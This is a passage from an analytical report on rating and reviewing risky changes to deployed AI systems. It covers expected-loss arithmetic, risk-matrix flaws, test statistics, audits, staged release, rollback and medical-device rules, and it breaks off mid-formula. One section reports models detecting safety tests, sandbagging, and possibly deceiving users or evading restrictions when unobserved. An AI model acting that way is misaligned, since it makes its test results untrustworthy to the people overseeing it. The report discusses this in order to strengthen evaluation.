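| Deployment | Uses per day | P(failure) | P(harm, given failure) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document drafting | 20,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 4 correctable errors a day |
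| Refund agent | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 wrong refunds a day, at $200 each: $2,000 |
| Clinic triage assistant | 500 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 a day, or one missed emergency every four days |

In the drafting tool, 200 documents a day are missing a detail. The writers notice the omission in all but four before sending them, and a follow-up email fixes those. The refund agent fails to ask whether the customer has already received a replacement, and the company's checks miss one case in ten. In the clinic, five patients a day do not receive a warning they need, and the nurse misses 5% of these cases.

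The clinic's deployment should rank highest, even though it has by far the fewest harmful events. A missed emergency can kill or permanently injure someone, whereas the company can correct a document and recover or absorb the cost of a bad refund.

The refund agent loses $2,000 a day and the clinic misses one emergency every four days on average, so the clinic's problem is worse if a missed emergency is worse than losing $8,000. Almost anyone would agree that it is, so ranking the two doesn't require a precise price for a patient's health. The ranking could change if the refund agent handled a thousand times as many requests, so a rating should record reach as well as severity.

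Averages can also hide bad days. Srivastava therefore asks for a stressed loss, which is the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, whether or not the scenario's probability is known. If nobody reads the clinic's conversations over a holiday weekend, missed emergencies rise from one every four days to five a day. If the refund checks stop working, the company loses $20,000 a day.

Testing gives the clinic less reassurance than it might expect. Srivastava calculates that 299 tests without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. But a rate just below 1% would still mean a missed emergency about every four days. The clinic would need about 27,000 tests without a failure to show that the update would cause no more than one missed emergency a year, assuming the nurse's performance stayed the same.

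The nurse's performance might well change too, because a shorter conversation gives the nurse less information to spot a problem. If the nurse then missed 10% of the bad replies instead of 5%, the expected harm would double even though the model failed at the same rate. A team that measured the safeguard before the update could not assume that the old figure still held.

### Ranking errors in risk matrices

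Many organizations rate risks with a matrix that combines frequency and severity. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), an influential critique, showed that such a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. In one of its examples, as Krisper retells it, two fuel leaks are rated under an earlier version of the military standard. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the first leak's severity is Negligible, so its risk is rated Medium, while the second's is rated High. Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, over five times as much as the second.

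The errors can be systematic. A rating scheme might score frequency and severity from 0 to 1 and divide each scale at 0.5, so that a hazard below 0.5 on both scales is low risk, one above 0.5 on both is high, and the rest are medium. If worse hazards are rarer, so that the two scores always add up to 0.75, every medium hazard carries less risk (severity times frequency) than every low one. For example, a hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is rated low and has a risk of 0.14, while one with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 is rated medium and has a risk of 0.09. A manager who dealt with the medium hazards first would therefore do worse than one who chose at random.

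*Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains that the underlying problem is geometric. On a graph of severity against probability, points with equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, but the borders between cells are horizontal or vertical. Where such a curve crosses a border, some points in the lower-rated cell have a higher risk than some points in the higher-rated one. Cox proved that if every risk in a matrix's highest category is greater than every risk in its lowest, those categories cannot share an edge, so the matrix needs at least three categories.

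Cox added two more conditions. A small increase in risk should not move a hazard straight from the bottom category to the top, and equal risks should get equal ratings at the extremes. Together, the three conditions require every cell in the lowest probability row and every cell in the lowest severity column to be in the bottom category. A very unlikely catastrophe would get the same rating as a very unlikely nuisance. The Department of Defense's matrix for general hazards departs from this rule by rating an improbable catastrophe as Medium. That seems reasonable for irreversible harm, but it means the ratings no longer simply approximate probability times severity.

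The military software matrix leaves out probability, so Cox's proofs do not apply to it in the same way. The Department of Defense states that the matrix "is not an assessment of risk". Its index shows how much work to do, and a team that read it as a ranking of expected harm would be misusing it. Cox's complaint that a single rating can cover very different risks still applies, as the Catastrophic category shows.

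Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, examined how much these errors matter in practice by building a matrix for twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81 between frequency and severity, which is the condition that worried Cox. The matrix still correctly separated the medium risks from the low ones, but the low category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000.

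Vatanpour and colleagues found an actual reversal, in which the matrix gave a smaller risk a higher rating, only after they added four artificial hazards based on the trend in the data. Two of these were rated medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus rated low had an estimated risk of 10. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to make them. This is modest support, because the real data covered few hazards and none with a high rating.

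### When raters disagree

Two people can also rate the same deployment differently. Cox warned that users could reach opposite ratings of a single risk, and Vatanpour and colleagues quote an ISO standard on risk assessment about "significant variation between raters". R-BED may have the same weakness, since Srivastava hypothesizes that reviewers will agree on the high-consequence label more often than chance would predict but has not tested this.

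In EnterpriseVal, Ali and colleagues use human graders' scores of a system's output only if the graders' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, is at least 0.6. Otherwise, they revise the grading instructions. A company could handle consequence ratings the same way by having two people separately rate a sample of deployments and rewriting any definition they often disagreed on. This would make the ratings more consistent, but both raters could still overlook the same harm.

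Disagreement between raters matters most near a boundary between tiers. If the worst outcome is irreversible, it makes sense to use the higher rating until the raters agree, because a tier that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high.

### Harms that the arithmetic leaves out

The loss identity works only for harms that a team can measure in units such as dollars, hours of lost service or people affected. Loss of dignity, psychological harm and damage to public institutions have no such unit. Under R-BED, a team records these harms in separate entries and never converts them into money to add them up. It can instead estimate the probability that each harm will reach a stated level. If the organization has prohibited a harm, no business benefit can justify it.

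The military categories don't put an explicit price on a death, but they still rank deaths and financial losses on the same scale. A death and a $10 million loss are both Catastrophic, so both require the same work. That may be reasonable when the only decision is how carefully to check the software, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which of the two to prevent.

The identity also covers only harm that starts with a failure, but some harm occurs without one. The shorter reply style might work as the developer intended, with no warning left out, and still seem so abrupt that a frightened patient might stop using the service and delay getting care. For such harm, Srivastava drops the failure term and multiplies the probability of the harm by its average severity. Tests for errors would not reveal this harm, so the clinic would have to ask patients or track what they did next.

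Srivastava treats misuse separately, calculating the expected loss as the probability that someone attempts it, times the probability that the attempt succeeds, times the resulting severity. The probability of an attempt depends partly on how the system behaves. If customers learned that the refund agent had begun asking fewer questions, more of them might file false claims, and an estimate from the month before the update would then be too low.

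These additional cases make a rating less exact. But if a company rated only what it could count, it would give the most attention to refunds in the three deployments above.

### Should a safeguard lower the rating?

The four methods disagree about this.

| Method | What determines the rating | Can a safeguard lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Severity and the software's control | Yes, by reducing the software's control |
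| ISO 26262 | Severity, exposure and controllability | Yes, if it helps people avoid the harm |
| R-BED's high-consequence label | Severity and reversibility | No |
| EnterpriseVal | Autonomy and consequence | Yes, if human checkpoints reduce autonomy |

One reason to lower a system's category when it has safeguards is that doing so encourages teams to build them, which makes the system safer. *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (Smith, 2018) advises military engineers who want a lower category to consider adding hardware controls or a check by an operator. The program could then save money on demanding tasks such as code analysis.

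The main objection is that a safeguard may do little in practice, as when a reviewer approves everything. Under R-BED, a team can count human review as a safeguard only after planting errors and measuring how many the reviewers catch at a realistic workload. Krisper similarly criticizes a common engineering method that multiplies severity by a score for how easily people can detect a failure. A good detection score can greatly reduce the result, even though the hazard is no less severe.

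Safeguards can also fail together. If two nurses each miss 5% of bad replies, the share that both miss could be from zero to 5%, depending on how many of the same cases they miss. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.25%, but this is right only if their mistakes are independent. ISO 26262 reflects this concern by letting a carmaker divide a strict requirement among components with lower levels only if those components are independent, redundant and diverse.

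Smith's method is a good way to test a claimed safeguard. The engineer draws a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to an accident, and assumes the software always fails. The resulting probability of an accident shows how much protection everything else provides. By Smith's rule of thumb, a probability between one in a thousand and one in 100 million suggests semi-autonomous software. A probability above one in a thousand means the software might count as autonomous, and the engineer must look more closely. These ranges depend on assumed error rates, such as one in a thousand for operators.

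Smith calculates the probability of harm given failure, which is the second factor in the loss identity. It was 2% for the drafting tool, 10% for the refund agent and 5% for the clinic. All three are far above one in a thousand, so by Smith's standard none of these safeguards is strong enough to justify a lower control category without further argument.

R-BED bases the label on the inherent consequence alone. Tested safeguards reduce a separate estimate of the remaining risk, which the person approving the system compares with what the organization will tolerate. This suits AI systems well because their safeguards change as often as their models do. If the clinic cuts the nurse's hours next year, its assistant will still have the high-consequence label. Under a method that had lowered the rating because of the nurse, someone would have to remember to raise it again.

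A drawback of a fixed label is that the clinic would not move to a lighter tier by hiring a second nurse. But if tests with planted errors showed that the nurses together caught nearly every bad reply, the clinic could still tolerate a higher failure rate in the model and would need fewer test conversations to show that an update was acceptable.

### The case for quantitative tiers

Some critics of matrices want to replace categories with numbers. Krisper recommends estimating a plausible range for each factor, simulating many outcomes, and comparing the spread of losses with what the organization is willing to accept. In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss tiers for advanced AI. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which reports on the meeting, recommends basing tiers on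 expected harm and estimating its likelihood and severity in numbers where possible, as the nuclear and aviation industries do.

A capability test shows that a model could help someone cause harm, but it does not show how likely that harm is. With numerical estimates, regulators could add up the risks from several companies, and a company could see whether a safeguard makes harm less likely or less severe. In one illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is a good place to start, because organizations already report incidents and minor AI-assisted attacks will probably come before major ones.

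They do not think tiers can be defined by numbers for every risk. The possible outcomes of losing control of an AI system vary too widely for a useful estimate of severity, and damage to fundamental rights may be impossible to quantify. In such cases they would define tiers by scenarios, with the full harmful scenario as the top tier and partial versions below it. If that is also impossible, they would define tiers by capability. They would also add a safety margin to each boundary, wider for higher tiers, so that measurement error does not put a borderline system in too low a tier.

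Language models are in one way easier to quantify than the software the Department of Defense had in mind, because a team can run a model on thousands of realistic cases and count the failures. The count is reliable only for cases like those in the test, and measuring a rare failure can take many cases, as with the clinic's 27,000 conversations. The team also has to choose a tier before running those tests, because the tier determines which tests to run. It can base that choice on severity and reversibility, then use the measured failure rates to decide whether a particular change is acceptable.

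Caputo and colleagues note that AI companies now mostly decide how much harm is acceptable. They argue that governments and the public should decide instead, because competitive pressure gives companies a reason to set the limit too high. They would let a company's safeguards move a system into a lower tier, and they suggest outside audits to confirm that the risk has fallen.

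## What each review tier should require before and after release

The review tier a team chooses after rating a deployment should determine how many tests to run, who checks them, who approves the release, how many users get the change first, and how quickly the team must be able to withdraw it.

### What grows stricter from tier to tier

The US military's software matrix gives each piece of software an index but describes the resulting work only in general terms. JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the software safety authorities of the US armed services, breaks that work into dozens of tasks. It numbers the levels of rigor from 4, the lightest, to 1, the strictest. At every level, programmers test each unit of safety-related code. At level 3 and stricter, the tests must exercise every statement in the program. Level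 2 adds tests of the program's decisions and of how it handles invalid inputs and failures. At level 1, the tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself, and engineers inspect the critical code in detail.

Some tasks are the same at every level. Safety staff examine every proposed engineering change for effects on safety and must sign off on any change to safety-related software. Once a system is in service, the program must also rerun regression tests on all the safety-related software it has changed, to check that whatever worked before still works.

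An AI developer could copy this arrangement. Every tier would require a record of the change, a named owner, a saved copy of the previous version and a rerun of the existing automated tests. Higher tiers would also require more evidence, from people less involved in the change, and a faster response after release. In the illustration below, Tier 1 is the least strict. The figures are invented, and a company would have to set its own based on how much harm it will tolerate.

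| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Recipe assistant | Document-drafting tool | Refund agent | Clinic triage assistant |
| Tests before release | 29 clean trials | 299 clean trials | 2,995 clean trials; forced failures of each safeguard | At least 2,995 clean trials, and more if the harm requires it; forced failures; attempts to provoke dangerous answers |
| Who tests | The team that made the change | The team, with a check by a colleague who did not work on the change | A separate team | A group with its own line to senior management, plus outsiders for major changes |
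| Who approves | Team lead | Product manager | A manager outside the product team | A senior safety officer with no stake in the release date |
| Staged release | None | 10% of users for a day | 1%, then 10%, then everyone, over a week | A trial alongside the old version, then a small group with a person checking every reply |
| Monitoring | Monthly look at complaints | Weekly review of a sample | Daily check of refunds paid | Daily check of conversations, and follow-up of patients |
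| Time to restore the old version | A day | Four hours | One hour | Minutes, with staff ready to take over |

A Tier 4 system will sometimes need an urgent fix before anyone can finish 2,995 trials. Srivastava allows exceptions to R-BED's rules if somebody records the reason, the approver and an expiry date. The release can then go ahead, but the team must still list the untested claim as unresolved. Otherwise, the company could easily forget that it never finished the tests.

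### How many clean trials a tier needs

If a system fails on an unknown share *p* of its uses, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 10%, for example, it would pass all of 29 trials only 4.7% of the time. So if all 29 trials pass, either the true failure rate is below 10% or the team got a result that had less than a 1 in 20 chance of happening.

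Setting the chance of such luck at exactly 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

**upper bound on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

| Trials, all without failure | The failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

The bound is close to 3 divided by the number of trials, so a limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many.

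Under R-BED, a team must set the failure rate it will tolerate before it starts testing. Otherwise it could run as many trials as it could manage and then declare the result good enough. It should also set the number of trials in advance. If one of 299 trials fails, the team no longer has evidence for the 1% limit, and it cannot keep adding trials until the figures look better. A plan that allowed for one failure would have needed 473 trials from the start.

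Requiring zero failures also rejects many good systems. One that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of passing 299 trials in a row. A larger test that tolerates a few failures would separate good systems from bad ones more reliably, but someone would have to judge the extra answers. If a clinician needs two minutes for each conversation, 299 trials take about 10 hours and 2,995 take about 100 hours. The 27,000 that the clinic needs would take 900 hours. A second AI model could grade the answers faster, though the team would then have to measure how often that model failed to flag a missing warning.

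### What clean trials cannot show

The formula works only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 300. Test conversations that clinic staff write will probably be clearer than messages from a frightened patient, so the assistant may do better on them.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability depends on where people use it. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. This is a good reason to run trials on the configured system, since a thousand clean trials of a model in a recipe assistant are not evidence about the same model in a clinic.

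Testing for the most dangerous failures takes too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a 10-hour mission. At that rate, a single failure would take on average more than a million years to occur with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought budgets for such expensive systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

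AI developers can test for rare failures more easily than flight-control engineers can. Flight software may process ten or more inputs a second, while a triage assistant faces far fewer cases, and its developer can run thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with only one input a day could meet the same target in 1.32 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. But they also noted that someone has to decide whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than producing it. To show that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations, a team would need about 300,000 trials without the harm. At two minutes each, checking them would take one person about five years of full-time work.

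A good record in service is also weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if all we know about a program is that it has run for a time *t* without failing, we should give it only even odds of lasting another *t*. On this reasoning, a chatbot update that has caused no incident in its first week has a 50% chance of getting through the second week without one, and about a 9% chance of getting through the next ten weeks. Improving these odds requires knowledge of the update from a source other than that first week.

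They applied similar reasoning to the methods that produce software. If a method has succeeded in all *n* attempts, the expected chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten trouble-free updates from one team, the next would therefore have a one-in-twelve chance of trouble, even if it resembled the others.

Repairs can make earlier trials out of date. A fix may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make a program. If a team finds a failure on trial 250, edits the system prompt and passes the remaining 49 trials, it has only 49 clean trials of the new version. Those support a failure rate below 5.9%, but the team wanted to show a rate below 1%. It would be risky to count the earlier 249 trials, because a small change to a model can have widespread effects.

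A Tier 4 review therefore cannot depend on trials alone. The team could add a safeguard that works whatever the model does, such as a rule in ordinary software that sends every mention of chest pain to a nurse. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence, but not to the extreme levels required of aircraft. If the team cannot get enough evidence by any means, its remaining choice is to give the system less power to do harm.

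### When the model recognizes the test

The calculation also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is now doubtful for some language models. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could detect when they were being evaluated.

A clean test record can be much weaker evidence if the model recognizes when it is being tested. If a model recognizes 90% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, only about 30 of 299 clean trials are evidence about real use, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 9.5%. If it recognizes every test, the trials provide no bound. The team cannot easily correct for this, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

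How much it matters that a model can recognize a test depends on the fault. If a new instruction makes a model so terse that it drops a dose warning, the model will probably drop the warning in tests as well. But a model might adjust other behaviors, such as deceiving users or getting around a restriction, when it appears to be under observation. Adding more trials of the same kind does little to detect those behaviors.

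Teams can make tests harder to recognize by building them from real conversations, with users' permission, or by mixing them into ordinary work. They can also examine the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that all but the most basic audits use such access, among other methods, to investigate "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A small deployer that rents a model from its developer has no such access, so it would have to get this evidence from the developer or an outside auditor.

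### Who should produce the evidence

R-BED grades the people who produce evidence by their distance from those who build or run the system:

- I0: the team assesses itself
- I1: a separate team under the same management does it
- I2: a group inside the organization with its own reporting line does it
- I3: an outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome does it

For high-consequence harm, R-BED does not accept I0 evidence alone, and the person who approves the release must be neither the business owner nor the head of the evaluation. Srivastava hypothesizes that independent testers find failures that builders miss but has not tested this. It is plausible because a builder who forgot about a type of failure when writing the prompt may well forget it again when writing the tests, though an independent tester can still run poor tests.

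A separate scale from L0 to L3 covers safeguards. The nurse's check at the clinic is L0 if it merely exists. It reaches L1 once someone has reviewed its design, for example to confirm that the assistant cannot bypass the nurse. L2 also requires the nurse to catch enough planted errors to meet a target the clinic set beforehand. L3 requires an independent party to verify that result. Srivastava would not let a team rely on a safeguard below L2 to prevent high-consequence harm, and expects L3. This is demanding for a small clinic, but the nurse's check is the patient's main protection against a bad reply.

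The military guide leaves independent reviews of requirements, code and later changes to the customer or contract, rather than tying them to the level of rigor. This works for the armed services because they write the contracts and can demand a review. Chatbot users have no such power, so AI developers would do better to follow aviation and make independence part of the tier.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of leading AI companies. An auditor at the lowest level largely takes the company's statements at face value, while one at the highest level assumes the company might be trying to cheat.

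| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Parts of the models' internals, internal records, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
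| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also computer hardware, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues loosely estimated that AAL-1 was achievable, AAL-3 was at least very difficult, and AAL-4 was infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of those developers. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditors. This addresses a weakness in ordinary outside testing, where a firm that hopes for repeat business has a commercial reason to be lenient.

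Audits of this kind are too slow and expensive to repeat for every behavior change. A developer that released five major updates a year, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would pay $1.5 million to $3 million for an AAL-1 audit of each. It could probably afford this, but the audits would delay each update by weeks. An AAL-2 audit might not finish before the next version was released. Even the cheapest audit is not feasible for a clinic that wants to edit a prompt.

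Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest combining periodic deep audits of slower-moving matters, such as a company's governance, with reviews after major changes and continuous automated checks of the system's behavior. In a tiered scheme, outside auditors could check the review process. They might rerun the tests for a few changes and confirm that the company stopped a release when the results required it.

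An internal audit department could do some of this more often. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe a department that reports directly to the board and can draw on outside specialists. They rate audits of a model's behavior as costly, quick to go out of date and disruptive to releases. Audits of governance, such as checks on who may approve or override a release, are cheaper and stay valid for longer. Each quarter, an internal auditor could check whether twenty recent Tier 1 changes belonged in that tier.

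How often auditors should visit depends partly on how often models are released. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss about three releases between visits. More frequent audits take more of the safety team's time. Employing the auditors in-house keeps sensitive information inside the company but makes their independence easier to doubt.

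Cost also creates pressure to skip steps. The military guide lets programs adapt its list of tasks, but JS-SSA warns that cuts driven by budget or schedule will probably increase the safety risk. A company that cannot afford the review for its highest tier should keep the system in that tier and restrict what it does.

### Release to a few users first

A staged release, in which a developer gives a change to a small share of users before everyone else, avoids some of the limits of testing. The cases are real, so developers don't have to guess what users will type, and the model has fewer signs of a test to recognize. But any failures during a staged release affect real people.

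Suppose an update causes serious harm to 1 user in 100,000, and the product has 100 million users. A release to 1% of them reaches a million people and harms about 10. A full release harms about 1,000. Stopping after the first stage would prevent about 990 cases, provided someone noticed the first 10.

Average satisfaction scores would not reveal the harmed users. If every harmed user cut their rating from 5 stars to 1, the average among the million users would fall by 0.00004 stars. Random variation in a million ratings would typically be about 0.001 stars, 25 times as large. In a full release, the share of harmed users would be the same, so the average would fall by the same amount. Random variation would shrink to about 0.0001 stars, still more than double the effect. The average could even rise if most people liked the update.

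Complaints may not help much either. If one harmed user in ten reports the problem, the company receives one report from the first stage. If the same harm already affected 1 user in 100,000 for other reasons, the company would have to notice two reports instead of one.

The company would do better to search for the harm directly. If an automated filter read one conversation from each of the million users, caught all 10 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, reviewers would have about 1,010 conversations to read, which would take about 34 hours at two minutes each. After a full release, they would have about 101,000 to read. The small first stage is valuable because a thorough search is still feasible then, but the company has to know what kind of harm to search for.

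Releasing a new version to a percentage of conversations is less useful for a small deployment. The clinic's assistant handles 500 conversations a day, so a 1% release would cover five a day and take about two months to reach 299. The clinic could instead run the new version on every conversation without showing its replies to patients. It would collect 299 cases in less than a day and 27,000 in 54 days. However, patients would be answering the old version's questions, so the clinic would learn little about how whole conversations with the new version would go.

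A small release still exposes the people in it to the full harm. Under R-BED, limiting the share of users reduces the scale of a harm but does not count as blocking the mechanism that causes it. In Srivastava's hypothetical refund example, the company may start with a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer tickets, but only because server checks stop excessive refunds and keep customers' accounts separate. The clinic would similarly need a nurse to read each reply before the patient saw it, at least until the evidence was stronger.

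### Monitoring after release

Monitoring should also increase with the consequences of deployment. R-BED's illustrative schedule for its highest priority includes a daily check of warning signals, a weekly review by a person and a monthly retest of safeguards. Permission to operate lasts at most 90 days. For the lowest priority, the signal check is monthly, the human review and safeguard retest are yearly, and permission can last up to 365 days. If a company lacks the staff to do all of this, it must list what it is not monitoring and may not move those items to a lower tier.

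Srivastava breaks preventing harm into the chance of detecting a failure, the chance of acting in time after detection, and the chance that the action then contains the failure. In the document-drafting tool, these might be 95%, 95% and 99%, which together stop 89% of failures from causing harm. In the clinic, staff might also detect 95% of bad replies but reach only 10% of those patients in time. Even if 99% of those interventions worked, the monitoring would stop only 9% of failures from causing harm. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the failures staff notice are as dangerous as the ones they miss.

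Companies often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight, including audits before deployment, monitoring during use and incident investigations, could degrade as models become more capable. If monitoring and testing can weaken for the same reason, a company should be cautious about using one to make up for the other.

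### Can fast rollback replace review?

There is a reasonable case for skipping much of the work before release if a company can quickly restore the previous version. Tests miss faults, as Anthropic's did with Claude Code, and every week of review delays improvements as well as mistakes. Rollback also has an advantage over a hurried repair because the previous version, unlike a newly patched one, has a record in service.

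Long trials of the recipe assistant would be more trouble than the faults they prevented. Users will notice a bad update within hours, the harm is slight, and the old version can be restored the same day.

For other systems, the value of a fast rollback depends on how long a fault stays hidden. The total harm is roughly the harm per day multiplied by the days needed to detect the fault and restore the old version. The refund agent from the earlier comparison lost $2,000 a day after its update. If the loss shows up in the accounts within a day, a one-hour rollback limits it to about $2,083, while a rollback that takes another day lets it reach $4,000. A fast rollback is worth paying for in this case, and together with a firm cap on refunds it could replace some of the trials before release.

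A target for rollback time is of little use without a target for detection time. The clinic's update caused one missed emergency every four days. If the clinic learns of these cases only from hospital records a month later, seven or eight patients will already have been harmed. Cutting the rollback from a day to five minutes would prevent, on average, a quarter of one case. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o once it had decided to, but users had already been talking to the flattering version before that decision.

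Some actions cannot be undone even when staff detect the fault at once. For example, restoring last week's model does not recover a deleted database. R-BED sorts an agent's actions into four classes: those with no outside effect, those software can reverse automatically, those people can reverse with effort or compensation, and those nobody can reverse. The team then picks a class, and a person must approve each action in that class or a less reversible one. A developer could apply this to a new release by letting the agent take reversible actions from the first day and allowing irreversible ones only after the early stages had gone well.

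Rollback can also fail because the new version has saved records that the old one cannot read, or it can reopen a security flaw that the new version fixed. Companies should therefore practice rolling back, although a few successful drills are only weak evidence that it will work. In Srivastava's hypothetical example, staff intervene in time in all ten monitoring drills, but the 95% interval for their success rate extends down to 69%.

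Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer roll the model back for everyone. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them and can remove the safeguards with further training. The developer can publish a corrected version and urge people to switch, and a clinic that runs its own copy can return to its previous version, but the developer can't force either change. Nor can the developer stage publication, because the first person to download the weights can pass them on to everyone else. A developer should therefore finish its strictest review before publishing the weights. It could also offer the model through its own servers for a few months first, while it can still withdraw it.

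## What sector regulators require when a model changes

A company can relax review tiers it wrote for itself. In medicine, aviation, cars and banking, regulators also have ways of handling software that changes after it enters service, and some of these already cover AI. The company usually makes the first classification of a change, but the question it must answer varies a lot between sectors.

### Safety classes for medical software

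Many medical device makers follow IEC 62304, an international standard for developing and maintaining their software. According to IntuitionLabs, a software consultancy, the standard has three safety classes: a Class A failure causes no injury or poses only an acceptable risk, a Class B failure could cause a non-serious injury, and a Class C failure could cause serious injury or death. For Class A, the manufacturer mainly has to define what the software should do and test that it does so. Class B adds a documented architecture and checks on each unit of code, and Class C adds a detailed design for every unit.

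The manufacturer chooses the class. MathWorks, which sells engineering software, says the choice depends on the worst hazardous situation a malfunction could cause, after accounting for safeguards outside the software. The clinic's triage assistant would start in Class C because a missed emergency can kill. If a nurse read every reply before the patient saw it, the manufacturer might argue for a lower class.

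The class applies to every update as well as to the first release. The standard has no lighter class for small edits, so a manufacturer that changes one line of Class C software must still check whether the change creates new ways to cause harm, and then carry out the Class C steps for whatever it altered.

A second edition will probably replace the three classes with two levels. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), Level I would replace Class A, and Level II would replace Classes B and C. Software that could cause a minor injury would then be in the same level as software that could kill someone. Some manufacturers may still separate B from C. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, reports that a national committee is discussing how manufacturers could restore much of that distinction in their own development plans.

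According to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), updated in October, the new edition is still a draft and nobody can claim conformity to it yet. Critical Software, an engineering company, puts the start of the final draft stage in May 2026 and expects publication in early to mid 2027, with formal adoption by regulators two to three years later. On that forecast, classes A to C will matter until about 2029 or 2030.

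### When a US device needs a new submission

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide whether a change to a medical device is serious enough to require another review by the agency. Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show directly that the device is safe and effective.

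Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a 510(k) device needs a new submission if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in its intended use. For a device with premarket approval, any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a submission, even if the effect isn't significant, with some exceptions. A change with a smaller effect can therefore require a submission when the device could do more harm.

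The manufacturer applies the test first. If it decides a change falls below the threshold, it documents the change in its own quality records, and for a device with premarket approval it also tells the FDA in a periodic report. The test does not depend on how much of the software changed. If the triage assistant were a regulated device, a one-line prompt edit that could make it omit urgent warnings would need a submission.

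### Approving changes in advance

Manufacturers of AI devices may want to retrain them often, and a separate submission each time would be slow. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve some changes before anyone makes them. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and it has three parts:

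- a description of the planned changes, including the performance the changed device must reach
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with the pass marks fixed beforehand
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and of how the protocol controls those risks

Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without going back to the agency, as long as it follows the protocol. The manufacturer will probably need a new submission before it makes a significant change outside the plan or departs from the protocol. Under the law, a device that deviates from its plan is generally considered adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. The FDA issued a new version of the guidance in August 2025, with the same three-part plan.

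In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, intensive-care software reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms. The plan allows this if the false-alarm rate falls significantly and the model's sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's.

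The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose that the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 3 percentage points. The manufacturer must then show that the retrained model detects more than 87% of cases. If the model detects a share *p* of *n* cases, an approximate lower bound on its true sensitivity, at 95% confidence, is:

**lower bound = p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n)**

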